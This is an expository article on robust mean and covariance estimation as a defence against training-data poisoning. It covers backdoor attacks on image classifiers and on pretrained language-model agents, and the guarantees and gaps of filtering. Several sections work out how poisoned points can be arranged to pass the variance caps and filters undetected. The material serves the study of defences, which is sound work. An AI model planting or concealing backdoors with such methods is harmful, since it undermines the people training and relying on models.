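# What robust estimation guarantees about removing poisoned training data

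## Contaminated training data and the three promises a filter could make

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. Any model trained on web pages or user submissions is vulnerable, because nobody can check every example by hand.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts these attacks by their aim. Some degrade the model on all inputs, and some change its output on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack trains the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch in an image, and leaves its behaviour on other inputs unchanged. Backdoors are hard to defend against because tests on ordinary data do not reveal them. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added 250 poisoned images to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs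 with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Some of the poisoned images, for example, were planes with one recoloured pixel and the label "bird". The trained network classified 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, as many as a network trained on clean data. It also gave the attacker's label to about 90% of the test images that carried the trigger, a share called the attack success rate.

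Language models are vulnerable too. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and then used clean data to train the resulting models as command-line agents. Their largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts containing the more effective of two triggers. It almost never issued the command without a trigger.

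The obvious defence is to score every training example for how anomalous it looks, discard the most anomalous, and train a model, called the downstream model, on the rest. Defenders usually score representations, the vectors that a network computes for its inputs at some chosen layer, because raw pixels and text vary too much for the poison to stand out. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that poisoned examples often leave a detectable trace in these representations. Tran and colleagues' intuition is that the trigger alone predicts the label, so a network learns to amplify it during training.

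Once the examples are vectors, they form a cloud of points in several hundred dimensions. Most of the points are clean and a few are poisoned, but the defender does not know which. Statisticians have studied contaminated data of this kind since the 1960s, and over the past decade they have found fast algorithms with proven guarantees about the cloud's mean and covariance.

### Means, variances and the attacker's share

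Let a clean point be a random vector X with d coordinates. Its mean μ = E[X] is the centre of the cloud of clean points. Its covariance Σ = E[(X − μ)(X − μ)ᵀ] is a d × d matrix that records the spread in every direction. For any vector v of length 1, vᵀΣv is the variance of the points' positions along v. The condition Σ ⪯ σ²I, which appears in most of the theorems, means that this variance is at most σ² for every such v, and it doesn't restrict the cloud's shape in any other way.

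Some such assumption is unavoidable. Without one, a distant point could be poison or an honest rarity, and no procedure could tell.

Two models of the attacker are common, and in both ε is the share of the data the attacker controls. In the older model, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, each data point comes from the clean distribution D with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution N with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)D + εN. The attacker picks N without seeing the clean sample and cannot remove any clean points.

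Strong contamination gives the attacker more power. After n clean points are drawn from D, the attacker inspects all of them and, knowing which algorithm the defender will run, replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The deletions matter because they can, for instance, remove one whole tail of the clean data. Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026), in their lecture notes *Robust Statistics*, call this a natural model of data poisoning. Someone who can only upload a few files to the web is much weaker, so a theorem proved under strong contamination covers them as well. In either model ε must be below one half, because an attacker who controls half the data can create a second cluster as large as the clean one, and the defender can't tell which is real.

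The running example for the theorems begins from 10,000 clean points with σ = 1. An attacker replaces 500 of them, leaving 9,500 clean points and 500 poisoned ones, so ε = 0.05. Where a dimension is needed, d = 500.

### How well the mean can survive

A single point placed far enough away can move the ordinary average anywhere. In one dimension, the remedies are old and simple. The University of Washington's *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025), a set of lecture notes, proves that the median of Gaussian data stays within order ε of the true mean. For data with bounded variance, dropping the extreme values at both ends and averaging the rest gives an error of order σ√ε, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

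Many dimensions are harder. Taking the median of each coordinate separately leaves an error of order ε in each of d coordinates, and these can add up to ε√d. The Tukey median, which looks at every direction at once, avoids that growth for Gaussian data but is NP-hard to compute. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, survey the algorithms that escaped the dilemma. Two of their results are the standard reference points. Both hold under strong contamination, with high probability, for an estimate μ̂ computable in polynomial time:

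- If Σ ⪯ σ²I, then ‖μ̂ − μ‖ is of order σ√ε.
- If the clean data are sub-Gaussian with identity covariance, then ‖μ̂ − μ‖ is of order ε√log(1/ε).

Sub-Gaussian means the tails in every direction are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and identity covariance means the variance is exactly 1 in every direction. "Of order" leaves out a constant factor, so the values for the running example, about 0.22 under the first assumption and about 0.09 under the second, are scales rather than guaranteed numbers.

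Neither rate can be improved by more than a constant factor. A small example adapted from the lecture by Hopkins and colleagues shows why for the first rate. Suppose the data are 9,500 zeros and 500 copies of the number 4.47, which is 1/√ε. They could be an honest sample from a distribution with mean 0.22 and variance 0.95, or 10,000 honest zeros of which the attacker replaced 500. Because the data are the same either way, any estimate of the mean is wrong by at least 0.11 in one of the two cases, however many points there are. Thinner tails reduce this ambiguity because an honest sub-Gaussian sample would not have 5% of its points 4.47 standard deviations out.

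For poisoned representations, the weaker rate of σ√ε is the realistic one, because the defender doesn't know the covariance of the network's representations. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, note that for a general unknown covariance Σ, filtering and reweighting methods keep an error term of √(ε‖Σ‖), where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. This term equals σ√ε, and it remains even if the clean data have light tails. The paper cites complexity results suggesting that efficient algorithms may not be able to do better.

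### Why the dimension drops out

Neither rate contains d, and the textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* shows why with a short calculation. If poison shifts the average by δ in some direction v, the poisoned points must lie on average δ/ε away from the true mean along v, because they are only an ε share of the data. They therefore add at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance along v.

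In the running example, a shift of 0.22 requires poison about 4.5 units out and adds about 1 to a variance that should be at most 1. A shift of 1 requires poison 20 units out and adds 20. A large shift therefore greatly increases the variance in one direction, which can be found from the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix (the direction of greatest variance). A filter removes or down-weights points far out along such directions until no direction has excessive variance. By then δ²/ε is at most a constant times σ², so δ is at most on the order of σ√ε. This argument applies to each direction separately, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

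The dimension d does affect the error through the sample size. The clean points have to behave well in all directions at once, and for bounded covariance that takes roughly d/ε of them, up to logarithmic factors. Oliveira and colleagues express this dependence as a separate error term, √(tr Σ / n), where tr Σ is the sum of the variances over all coordinates. With 500 coordinates of variance 1 and 10,000 points, this term is 0.22, the same as the contamination term. Ten times as much data would cut it to 0.07, but the contamination term would stay at 0.22 if the attacker still controlled 5% of the data.

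### A share of what?

The value of ε depends on which data the poisoned examples are counted against. The 250 poisoned images of Tran and colleagues equal 5% of the images with the target label, but 0.5% of the whole training set. Their method examines each label separately, so the relevant share is 5%. Hu and colleagues count against the entire corpus, which has no labels to divide it by, and they measured some attack success even at 0.0005%, or one part in 200,000.

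Suppose the 10,000 points of the running example are one of ten equally large classes. Counted over all 100,000 points, the same 500 poisoned points give ε = 0.005, and √ε falls from 0.22 to 0.07. This drop does not mean better protection, because σ changes too, since the spread of the whole dataset includes the gaps between classes. A smaller group of poisoned points must also lie further from the clean mean to be noticeable. A cluster at distance Δ from that mean adds roughly εΔ² to the variance, so to add as much as σ² it must lie σ/√ε away, which is 4.5σ at a share of 5% and 14σ at 0.5%. Rarer poison is therefore less of a threat to the mean but harder to find. NIST likewise reports that, in practice, sanitization works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks.

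### Why distance from the centre is a poor test

A simpler defence is to discard points far from the centre. In high dimensions, this catches little besides extreme outliers, because clean points are also far from the centre, nearly all at the same distance.

In d-dimensional Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, a point's squared distance from the mean is the sum of d squared deviations, each averaging 1, so it is close to d. The University of Washington lecture *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025) shows that the probability that the squared distance differs from d by more than t√d is at most 2e^(−ct), for some constant c. For d = 500, the typical distance is 22.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The clean points therefore lie in a thin shell, with almost none near the mean, and any distance cut-off that spares them has to lie beyond that shell.

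An attacker can then put all 500 poisoned points inside the shell, 22.4 from the mean and all in the same direction. Every point passes the distance test, but together they move the average by 0.05 × 22.4 ≈ 1.1, five times the scale that robust estimators achieve. The general formula for this shift is ε√d, which grows without limit as dimensions are added. But the poisoned points are obvious along the direction they share, where clean points have a standard deviation of 1 and the poisoned points are 22 units from the mean. They raise the variance in that direction to about 25.

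Distances also overlap in real representations, which are not Gaussian. Tran and colleagues compared 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images and found that the lengths of their representation vectors overlapped substantially, but their positions along the direction of greatest variance clearly separated the two groups. Poison designed to look normal can defeat a wider range of tests. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24% with 3% poisoned data, despite defences that included a distance test.

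### Three promises

Someone about to train on filtered data would want some combination of three guarantees. The first limits how much poison remains, for instance to at most 20 of the 500 poisoned points. The second limits how much clean data the filter removes, for instance to at most 300 of the 9,500 clean points. The third limits either the downstream model's ordinary test error or the attack success rate. These are separate guarantees because a backdoored model can be accurate on ordinary inputs.

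A filter can meet one of these promises without meeting the others. Deleting the entire dataset, for example, removes all the poison but also all the clean data. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a study of speech-command recognition, describes a defence that removed 99% of the poison, leaving 54 poisoned samples, and discarded no more than 8% of the benign data in any scenario tested. By the first two measures that is a good result. In the same experiments, however, a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to make the attack success rate spike, while ordinary accuracy held steady at about 95%. Whether 54 samples are few enough to be harmless depends on the model and the attack, and the removal percentage doesn't reflect either.

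An error bound on the mean guarantees that the estimate μ̂ is close to μ, which is none of the three promises. Some estimators that satisfy such a bound, including the Tukey median, never sort points into kept and discarded. Even when a filter does the estimating, the bound can hold with every poisoned point still in place. If the attacker scatters the 500 points over the shell in random directions instead of stacking them in one, their pulls on the average mostly cancel, and the total shift is about 0.05, well within the error that the theorems allow. Diakonikolas and Kane observe that it may be impossible in principle to tell such points from clean ones. They add that estimating a mean doesn't require it, because an algorithm has to detect only the "consequential outliers", the ones that can move the estimate significantly. That definition doesn't consider how the 500 points would affect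 a network trained on them.

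## What an error bound on the mean or covariance implies about the poison that stays

A filter has to catch only consequential outliers, because poison cannot shift the mean far without adding excess variance. A lemma makes this argument precise, and according to Diakonikolas and Kane, every known algorithm for robust mean estimation relies on some version of it. The lemma's short proof also shows how much poison can stay, and how far from the mean, without violating the error bound.

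### Stability

Because a strong attacker can delete clean points, the lemma needs clean data whose mean and variance survive deletions. The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* defines this property for data scaled to variance 1. A set S of clean points is (ε, δ)-stable if two conditions hold for every vector v of length 1 and every subset S′ containing at least a 1 − ε share of S:

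- the average of v·(x − μ) over S′ is within δ of zero;
- the average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ is within δ²/ε of 1.

*Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2021) extends the definition to data with variance σ² by multiplying the limit on the mean by σ and the limit on the variance by σ².

Deleting the tails does the most damage. In a large Gaussian sample with ε = 0.05, deleting the top 5% along v moves the mean by 0.11. Deleting the 5% farthest from the mean, on both sides, lowers the variance from 1 to 0.76. A δ of 0.11 covers both cases, because 0.11²/0.05 = 0.24, which equals the drop in variance. For sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance in general, δ is of order ε√log(1/ε).

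Heavier tails weaken the guarantee. If we assume only that the clean distribution has bounded variance, δ is of order √ε, and a clean sample can fail the conditions because a few of its points lie extremely far out. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia prove that a large enough sample still contains, with high probability, a stable subset that omits only a small share of the points, of order ε. The proofs then count the omitted clean points as the attacker's, so for heavy-tailed data the theory does not distinguish poison from rare clean points. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2025) does this explicitly, doubling ε to account for the omitted points.

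### The certificate lemma

Let T be the data after an attacker has replaced an ε fraction of a stable set, and let μ_T and Σ_T be the sample mean and covariance of T. By the lemma, if the largest eigenvalue of Σ_T is at most 1 + λ, then ‖μ_T − μ‖ is at most of order δ + √(ελ). This eigenvalue is the variance in the direction of greatest spread. A defender can compute it without knowing which points are poisoned, so a small value certifies that μ_T is close to μ.

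For the proof, let m_c and Σ_c be the mean and covariance of the clean points that survived, and m_p and Σ_p those of the poison. The covariance of the whole dataset splits into a clean part, a poison part and a part due to the gap between the two means:

Σ_T = (1 − ε)Σ_c + εΣ_p + ε(1 − ε)(m_p − m_c)(m_p − m_c)ᵀ

1. Let g be the length of the gap m_p − m_c, and let v be the vector of length 1 that points along it. The variance of the whole dataset along v is (1 − ε)vᵀΣ_c v + εvᵀΣ_p v + ε(1 − ε)g². The cap on the top eigenvalue keeps this sum at or below 1 + λ.
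2. The poison's own variance, vᵀΣ_p v, cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves the inequality true. Stability keeps the clean variance, vᵀΣ_c v, at or above 1 − δ²/ε − δ². (The δ² appears because stability measures spread around μ, while Σ_c measures it around m_c.)
3. Rearranging, and using δ ≥ ε, gives ε(1 − ε)g² ≤ λ + 2δ²/ε. The gap g is therefore at most of order √(λ/ε) + δ/ε.
4. The error of the average is μ_T − μ = (m_c − μ) + ε(m_p − m_c). Stability limits the length of m_c − μ to δ, and the remaining term has length εg. Together they are of order δ + √(ελ).

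With the constants kept, the error is at most 2.8δ + 1.3√(ελ) whenever ε ≤ 1/3.

The Washington lecture proves a version for clean data with variance at most C in every direction. It bounds the distance between the average of T and the average of the original clean sample by (√(2Cε) + √(ε‖Σ_T‖))/(1 − ε), where ‖Σ_T‖ is the top eigenvalue of Σ_T. For C = 1, ε = 0.05 and a top eigenvalue of 2, the bound is 0.67.

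Oliveira and colleagues prove the result for weighted data too, which matters because many filters lower a point's weight instead of deleting it. Their proof truncates each point's position along v at a threshold B and bounds the excess separately. Only a small number of points can exceed B, and the argument is the same whether they are poison or clean points from the tail.

### How far out the remaining poison can be

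Read backwards, the lemma gives the distance at which poison can stay. Suppose that after filtering a share ρ of the data is still poison, that the clean points have variance 1 in every direction, and that the filter stops once no direction has variance above 2. The attacker does best by putting all the remaining poison at one spot, at distance Δ from the clean mean, because its own variance is then zero. The variance along the line to that spot is (1 − ρ) + ρ(1 − ρ)Δ². Setting this equal to 2 gives

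Δ² = (1 + ρ) / (ρ(1 − ρ)).

For ρ = 0.05, Δ² = 1.05/0.0475 = 22.1, so Δ = 4.7. The poison therefore moves the average by ρΔ = 0.05 × 4.7 = 0.24. The same calculation for smaller amounts of poison, in a filtered dataset of 10,000 points, gives the following.

| Residual poison | Number of points | Tolerated distance Δ | Shift of the mean, ρΔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 4.7σ | 0.24σ |
| 0.5% | 50 | 14.2σ | 0.07σ |
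| 0.05% | 5 | 44.7σ | 0.02σ |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100σ | 0.01σ |

If the number of poisoned points falls by a factor of 100, the variance cap allows each to lie about 10 times farther from the mean, but together they shift the mean about a tenth as much. An attacker who needs only a few extreme examples can therefore place them farther out than one who needs hundreds.

Pruning extreme points beforehand doesn't necessarily help. The textbook chapter suggests first removing every point more than 10√d from the coordinate-wise median. In 500 dimensions that radius is 224, so it would not remove the poisoned points in any row of the table. A tighter radius would remove the single point at 100σ and the five at 44.7σ, since nearly all clean Gaussian points lie about 22.4σ from the mean. But that is a separate test, and the lemma doesn't depend on it.

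A cap of 2 is also fairly strict. In 10,000 clean Gaussian points with 500 coordinates, chance alone raises the largest sample variance in any direction to about 1.5. The proof in the University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025) uses a cap of at least 11, for clean data with variance up to 2. With a cap of 11 and clean variance 1, the 500 poisoned points could sit 14.5σ away and move the mean by 0.73σ.

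The table doesn't account for the attacker's ability to delete clean points. Suppose the attacker replaces the 500 clean points farthest out on the side opposite the poison. Deleting them moves the clean mean 0.11 towards the poison. It also lowers the clean variance to 0.81, which lets the attacker place poison 5.1σ from the new clean mean instead of 4.7σ. The total shift rises from 0.24 to 0.36. The four steps of the proof give a limit of 0.39 for δ = 0.11, so the lemma is nearly tight here.

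### Three ways to keep all 500 points

The distances in the table assume that all the poison pulls in one direction. In other arrangements, every poisoned point in the running example can stay while the bound on the mean holds. In each arrangement, the clean points again have variance 1 in every direction, and the cap is 2.

The simplest way to add poison without moving the mean is to centre it on the clean mean μ. If 250 points sit at distance a on one side of μ and 250 at the same distance on the opposite side, their effects on the mean cancel. The variance along that line is 0.95 + 0.05a², which stays within the cap up to a = 4.6. The attacker could also put all 500 points exactly at μ. They would stand out in the nearly empty centre of the cloud, but they would lower the variance in every direction and leave the mean unchanged.

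Poisoned points scattered in random directions at distance √d = 22.4 barely change the average or the variance. In the direction of any one poisoned point, that point adds 22.4²/10,000 = 0.05 to the variance, the other 499 together add about 0.05, and the clean points contribute 0.95, for a total of about 1.05. Even in the direction where the poisoned points line up best, the variance is only about 1.15.

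The poisoned points can also be much farther out. Since the example has as many dimensions as poisoned points, the attacker can put one point on each axis. A point at distance a adds a²/10,000 to the variance along its own axis and nothing along the others, so the variance cap tolerates all 500 at a distance of 102σ, where any sensible distance test would catch them. Each coordinate of the average moves by 0.01σ, and the 500 shifts combine to 0.23σ.

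In all three cases the top eigenvalue starts within the cap. The filter in the Washington lecture checks the eigenvalue before each round of removals, so it would stop immediately and return the average of all 10,000 points. Its estimate would meet the guarantee even though it had removed no poison, so the lemma sets no minimum number of removals.

### Consequential for what?

Diakonikolas and Kane describe the dangerous case as a "conspiracy" of outliers, in which many points push the average the same way. "Consequential" in this sense describes a group of points, so the term can't be used to sort individual examples into harmful and harmless ones. One poisoned point at distance 22.4 moves the average of 10,000 points by only 0.002. The total shift from all 500 poisoned points could be 1.1 or about 0.05, depending on where the other 499 are.

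A bound on ‖μ_T − μ‖ limits only the poison's effect on the mean. It is equivalent to a bound on the error in the average of v·x for every unit vector v, so it covers the averages of linear functions of the data. If a defender needs only such averages, such as the centre of each class, poison that doesn't move them is harmless.

Training a network is different because the network fits nonlinear functions to individual examples. Five points at 44.7σ barely change any average, but they resemble nothing in the clean data. A flexible model can learn a separate response to them without losing accuracy elsewhere, and the lemma does not rule this out.

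### What a covariance bound adds

Another weakness of the variance cap is that it is the same in every direction. Suppose the clean data have standard deviation 1 in most directions but only 0.1 along some v. With the cap still at 2, the 500 poisoned points can sit √((2 − 0.0095)/0.0475) ≈ 6.5 units out along v. That is 65 times the clean standard deviation in that direction.

Robust covariance estimation deals with this by measuring error relative to the clean variance in each direction. Let Σ̂ be an estimate of the clean covariance Σ. The matrix Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2) expresses the estimate in units in which the clean data have variance 1 everywhere, so a perfect estimate gives the identity matrix I. Novikov (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians*, uses two measures of the difference from I:

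- The relative spectral norm is the largest error in any single direction. If it is η, then vᵀΣ̂v lies between (1 − η) and (1 + η) times vᵀΣv for every v.
- The relative Frobenius norm, also called the Mahalanobis distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the difference. It combines the errors in all directions, and it can be up to √d times larger than the spectral norm.

For Gaussian data, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) gives an algorithm whose error in the Frobenius measure is of order ε log(1/ε). At ε = 0.05 this is 0.15, which again indicates scale and is not a guaranteed bound. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the same approach gives an error of order √ε for any distribution whose fourth moments are suitably bounded in terms of its covariance.

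Outside the Gaussian case, the good rates need some other structure. Novikov recovers the ε log(1/ε) rate for spectral error with elliptical distributions, which are stretched versions of spherically symmetric ones. For the heaviest tails, only the shape of the covariance is recoverable, not its overall scale. For log-concave distributions, a family that includes Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex bodies, *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) obtains a spectral error of order m²ε^(1 − 2/m) by controlling m moments. At ε = 0.05 and m = 4, this expression is 3.6, which is useless unless the hidden constant is small. Letting m grow with log(1/ε) improves the error to order ε log²(1/ε), or about 0.45, but the sample size and running time are then no longer polynomial.

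These bounds also need far more data. The 2016 theorem assumes a sample of order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, which is 100 million points for d = 500 and ε = 0.05. In *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that any efficient algorithm needs on the order of d² samples even in the spectral norm, or 250,000 here. A defender with 10,000 examples per class and 500-dimensional representations has far fewer than either figure.

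Their paper is about robust principal component analysis, an easier problem that requires only finding a direction whose clean variance is close to the largest. A simple filter for that problem stops once the variance in the top direction looks right, so it can leave poison in a low-variance direction as long as that direction doesn't become the top one.

### How the covariance filter works

Estimating a covariance amounts to estimating a mean. If X has mean zero, Σ is the average of the matrix XXᵀ, so a filter can treat each XXᵀ as a long vector and look for directions of excess variance among those vectors. But the variance of XXᵀ depends on Σ, which is unknown. For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas and Kane therefore start with a rough upper bound on Σ. Twice the sample covariance is a safe choice, because poison can inflate the sample covariance a great deal but can't shrink it much. Rescaling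 the data by this bound and estimating again gives a better bound, and repeating this brings the error down to order √ε. Gaussian tail bounds then reduce it to order ε log(1/ε).

The University of Washington's *Lecture 8* (2025) explains the filter in terms of quadratic functions p(x) = xᵀAx, where the squared entries of A sum to 1. Suppose the contaminated data have been rescaled to covariance I while the true covariance differs from I by η in the Frobenius norm. Then the average of some quadratic function p is wrong by η. Because the poison is only an ε share of the data, p must average about η/ε on the poisoned points, and these points add about η²/ε to the average of p². The mean lemma uses the same calculation with linear functions. To find the p with the largest excess, the filter computes the top eigenvector of a matrix that has 125,250 rows when d = 500.

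One of these quadratic functions is the squared distance from the centre, divided by √d. In the running example it averages 22.4 on clean Gaussian points, with a standard deviation of 1.4. For poison placed at μ it is 0, about 16 standard deviations below that average. So the filter for Gaussian covariance includes a distance test that catches points that are too close to the centre as well as points that are too far away.

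### What a covariance bound rules out

The 2016 algorithm returns a weighted average of XXᵀ over the samples it keeps, so its error bound directly prevents the kept data from having a second moment far above the clean level in any direction. If the limit is 15% above the clean variance and poison makes up a share ρ of the kept data, the clean points contribute 1 − ρ times the clean variance. The remaining poison can then have a typical distance of at most √((0.15 + ρ)/ρ) clean standard deviations along any direction. This limit is 2.0 when poison is 5% of the data, 5.6 at 0.5% and 17.3 at 0.05%, compared with 4.7, 14.2 and 44.7 under the variance cap. In the narrow direction of the earlier example, the 500 points could be 0.2 units out instead of 6.5.

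With enough data for the theorem to apply, and the same proportions of poison, the bound also excludes some of the arrangements that left the mean unchanged. Poison split between two opposite sides can be at most 2.0σ from the mean, down from 4.6σ. Poison spread over the axes at 102σ is excluded because it roughly doubles the variance in every direction. A clump at the clean mean lowers the variance by 5% in each of 500 directions. That is within the limit for the spectral norm, but the error in the Frobenius norm is 0.05 × √500 ≈ 1.1, well above the limit of 0.15.

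Poison in random directions at distance √d still passes. On average, its second moments equal those of the clean data, so the covariance stays correct however much of it remains. Better estimates would not be enough to identify the poison either. For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas and Kane combine the mean and covariance estimates into a fitted distribution that differs from the clean one by order ε log(1/ε) in total variation, so the two assign nearly the same probability to every event. Even a defender who knew the clean distribution exactly could not identify poison placed where clean points were just as likely to fall.

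### What second moments leave open

Rare, distant poison can raise the variance slightly while raising higher moments a lot. Five points in 10,000 at 17.3σ raise the variance by 15%, but they raise the fourth moment (the average fourth power of the distance along v) from the Gaussian value of 3 to about 48. An error bound on the covariance alone allows this. The Gaussian filter wouldn't allow it, because the filter limits the variance of quadratic functions, which depends on fourth moments, but it doesn't control sixth moments.

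Bounding higher moments tightens the limit on how far the remaining poison can lie from the mean. A lecture from the University of Washington generalises the certificate to k-th moments. If a filter lets the k-th moment reach about twice its Gaussian value, five poisoned points in 10,000 can lie 44.7σ away when k = 2, 8.8σ when k = 4 and 5.6σ when k = 6. These tests assume that the clean data have well-behaved higher moments. If the clean data are heavy-tailed, a large fourth moment is not evidence of poison.

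These calculations don't use labels. If a fixed network computes the representations and the filter runs over all classes together, an attacker can change the labels of 500 images without changing any vector, and therefore without changing the mean, the covariance or any higher moment. Filtering each label separately, as Tran and colleagues do, can reveal mislabelled images only if their representations differ from those of the other images in their new class.

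Even within one class, a trigger can be too weak to noticeably change the mean or covariance. Suppose it shifts the representations of 5% of the points by one standard deviation in one direction and leaves their distribution otherwise the same as that of clean points. The mean moves by 0.05 and the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 1.05, both within the error that the theorems permit when an attacker controls 5% of the data. If the attacker controlled only 0.05%, a shift of 17 standard deviations would still raise the variance by less than 15%. Whether a network learns to respond to either shift depends on the training and can't be determined from the mean or covariance.

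## How many clean points a filter may discard

Some points far out along a high-variance direction are clean, and a filter cannot tell them from poison. Diakonikolas and Kane stress that a filter "cannot afford to remove only outliers". An early method they describe removed only outliers, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension. Later filters are designed to remove some clean points, but fewer, on average, than poisoned ones. Because the attacker contributed a limited number of points, this also limits how many clean points are lost.

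### The randomized filter

*Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* gives a filter that needs only stable clean data, scaled to variance 1. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the mean μ_T and covariance of the current data, and the top eigenvector v of the covariance. If the variance along v is within the cap, stop.
2. Give each point x the raw score g(x) = (v·(x − μ_T))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
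3. Keep the scores of the ε share of points that score highest, and set all other scores to zero. Call the result f(x).
4. Remove each point with probability f(x)/f_max, where f_max is the highest score, and start again with the points that remain.

Every round removes at least the top-scoring point, so the filter must eventually stop. By the certificate lemma, the mean of the remaining points is then close to the true mean, provided the filter has not removed too many clean points.

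The filter works best against a crude attack. When the 500 poisoned points are all placed in one direction at distance 22.4, they shift the mean 1.1 units in that direction. Each then scores about 451, while an average clean point scores 2.3. Because the poisoned points all share the highest score, the filter removes all of them and no clean points in the first round.

### Why clean points hold at most half the score

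In less extreme cases, some clean points are among those with the highest scores. The filter still works if clean points account for at most half of the total score. It removes each point with probability proportional to its score, so each round then removes, in expectation, at least as many poisoned points as clean ones.

The textbook's proof that the clean share is this small assumes that the variance along v is 1 + λ, with λ greater than 8δ²/ε. Here δ is the stability parameter, S is the original clean sample and |S| is its size.

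- The raw scores of all points add up to (1 + λ) times the number of points. Stability keeps the clean points' part of this sum close to |S|, so most of the excess must come from poison. The poisoned points' scores add up to at least ⅔λ|S|, which is more than 5.3|S|δ²/ε.
- The list of top scorers has room for every poisoned point and contains the highest scores in the data. Its total is therefore at least as large as the poison's total.
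- The clean points on the list are at most an ε share of the data. Stability limits how much variance so small a group can contribute, and their scores add up to at most about 2|S|δ²/ε.

Clean points therefore contribute at most about 2/5.3, or three eighths, of the score. When ε is small, the leftover terms in the proof are too small to raise that share to one half.

With δ = 0.11, the value that covered Gaussian data at ε = 0.05, the condition on λ means the proof applies only while the variance exceeds 2.9. A defender who sets the cap at 2 may well get good results, but the proof doesn't cover the last rounds.

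### Keeping count of the losses

The textbook combines the two kinds of error in one number:

d = (poisoned points still in the data) + (clean points the filter has removed).

Removing a poisoned point lowers d by 1, and removing a clean point raises it by 1. Each round removes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones in expectation, so d never rises in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale. Since d starts at no more than ε|S|, which is 500 in the running example, its expected value stays at or below 500 however many rounds the filter takes.

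A single run can do worse than the expectation. If we halt the filter the first time d reaches 1,500, the expected value of d when the filter stops is still at most 500. If the chance of reaching 1,500 were more than one in three, those runs alone would push the expectation above 500. So with probability at least 2/3, d never exceeds 3ε|S|, or 1,500. If all 1,500 were discarded clean points, the filter would have removed about 16% of the 9,500 clean points.

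For other values of k, the same argument gives a limit of kε|S| with probability at least 1 − 1/k, as long as the clean data remain stable after the larger loss. For k = 3, the textbook requires the clean data to remain stable when a 4ε fraction is deleted, because the attacker may delete an ε fraction before the filter removes up to 3ε. It also requires ε to be below 1/12.

In the textbook's informal summary, the filter removes at most a 2ε fraction of the clean points with probability 2/3, which seems to contradict the 3ε in the proof. The two figures fit together if 2ε refers to the excess of clean points removed over poisoned points removed. That excess starts at 0 when d starts at 500, and the two then rise and fall together, so d reaches 1,500 exactly when the excess reaches 1,000. The clean loss itself can be as high as 1,500 if the filter also removes all 500 poisoned points. Some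 possible outcomes in the running example:

| What the filter removes | Poison left | Clean points removed | d | Clean minus poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| All the poison and nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0 | −500 |
| All the poison and 500 clean points | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 1,000 clean points and no poison | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| All the poison and 1,500 clean points | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |

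Diakonikolas and Kane's earlier survey has even larger constants for the same algorithm, but only because it counts points differently. Its count includes the 500 clean points that the attacker deleted, so it starts at 2ε|S| and the limit is 6ε|S|. Subtracting those 500 points leaves a limit of 2,500 on d, compared with 1,500 in the textbook.

Every row of the table is within the limit, including the first. A filter that removes nothing has d = 500 and meets the bound. The bound on d therefore limits how many clean points the filter discards, but it doesn't force the filter to remove any poison. Only the variance cap can force that, and the previous section showed that all 500 poisoned points can stay within the cap.

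A defender can't observe d but can count the points the filter has removed. If d never exceeds 1,500, that count is at most 2,000 (the 500 poisoned points and 1,500 clean ones). If the count is higher, the run has failed, and the defender can start again with new random draws. Rohatgi and Syrgkanis (2021), in *Robust Generalized Method of Moments*, use a looser version of this check for a filter inside an econometric estimator. They rerun the filter until at least (1 − 10ε)n of the n points remain, which each run achieves with probability at least 9/10. At ε = 0.05, a run could pass that check after removing half the data.

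### Removing points one by one, or only in part

The proof fixes each point's removal probability but not how the removals depend on one another. In the simplest version, the filter draws one random threshold between 0 and f_max and removes every point that scores above it. A low draw can remove many clean points at once. This version still has advantages, according to the textbook. Because d cannot rise in expectation, a chance of unusually bad runs must come with a chance of unusually good ones, and on real poisoned datasets this filter typically finishes in a few rounds.

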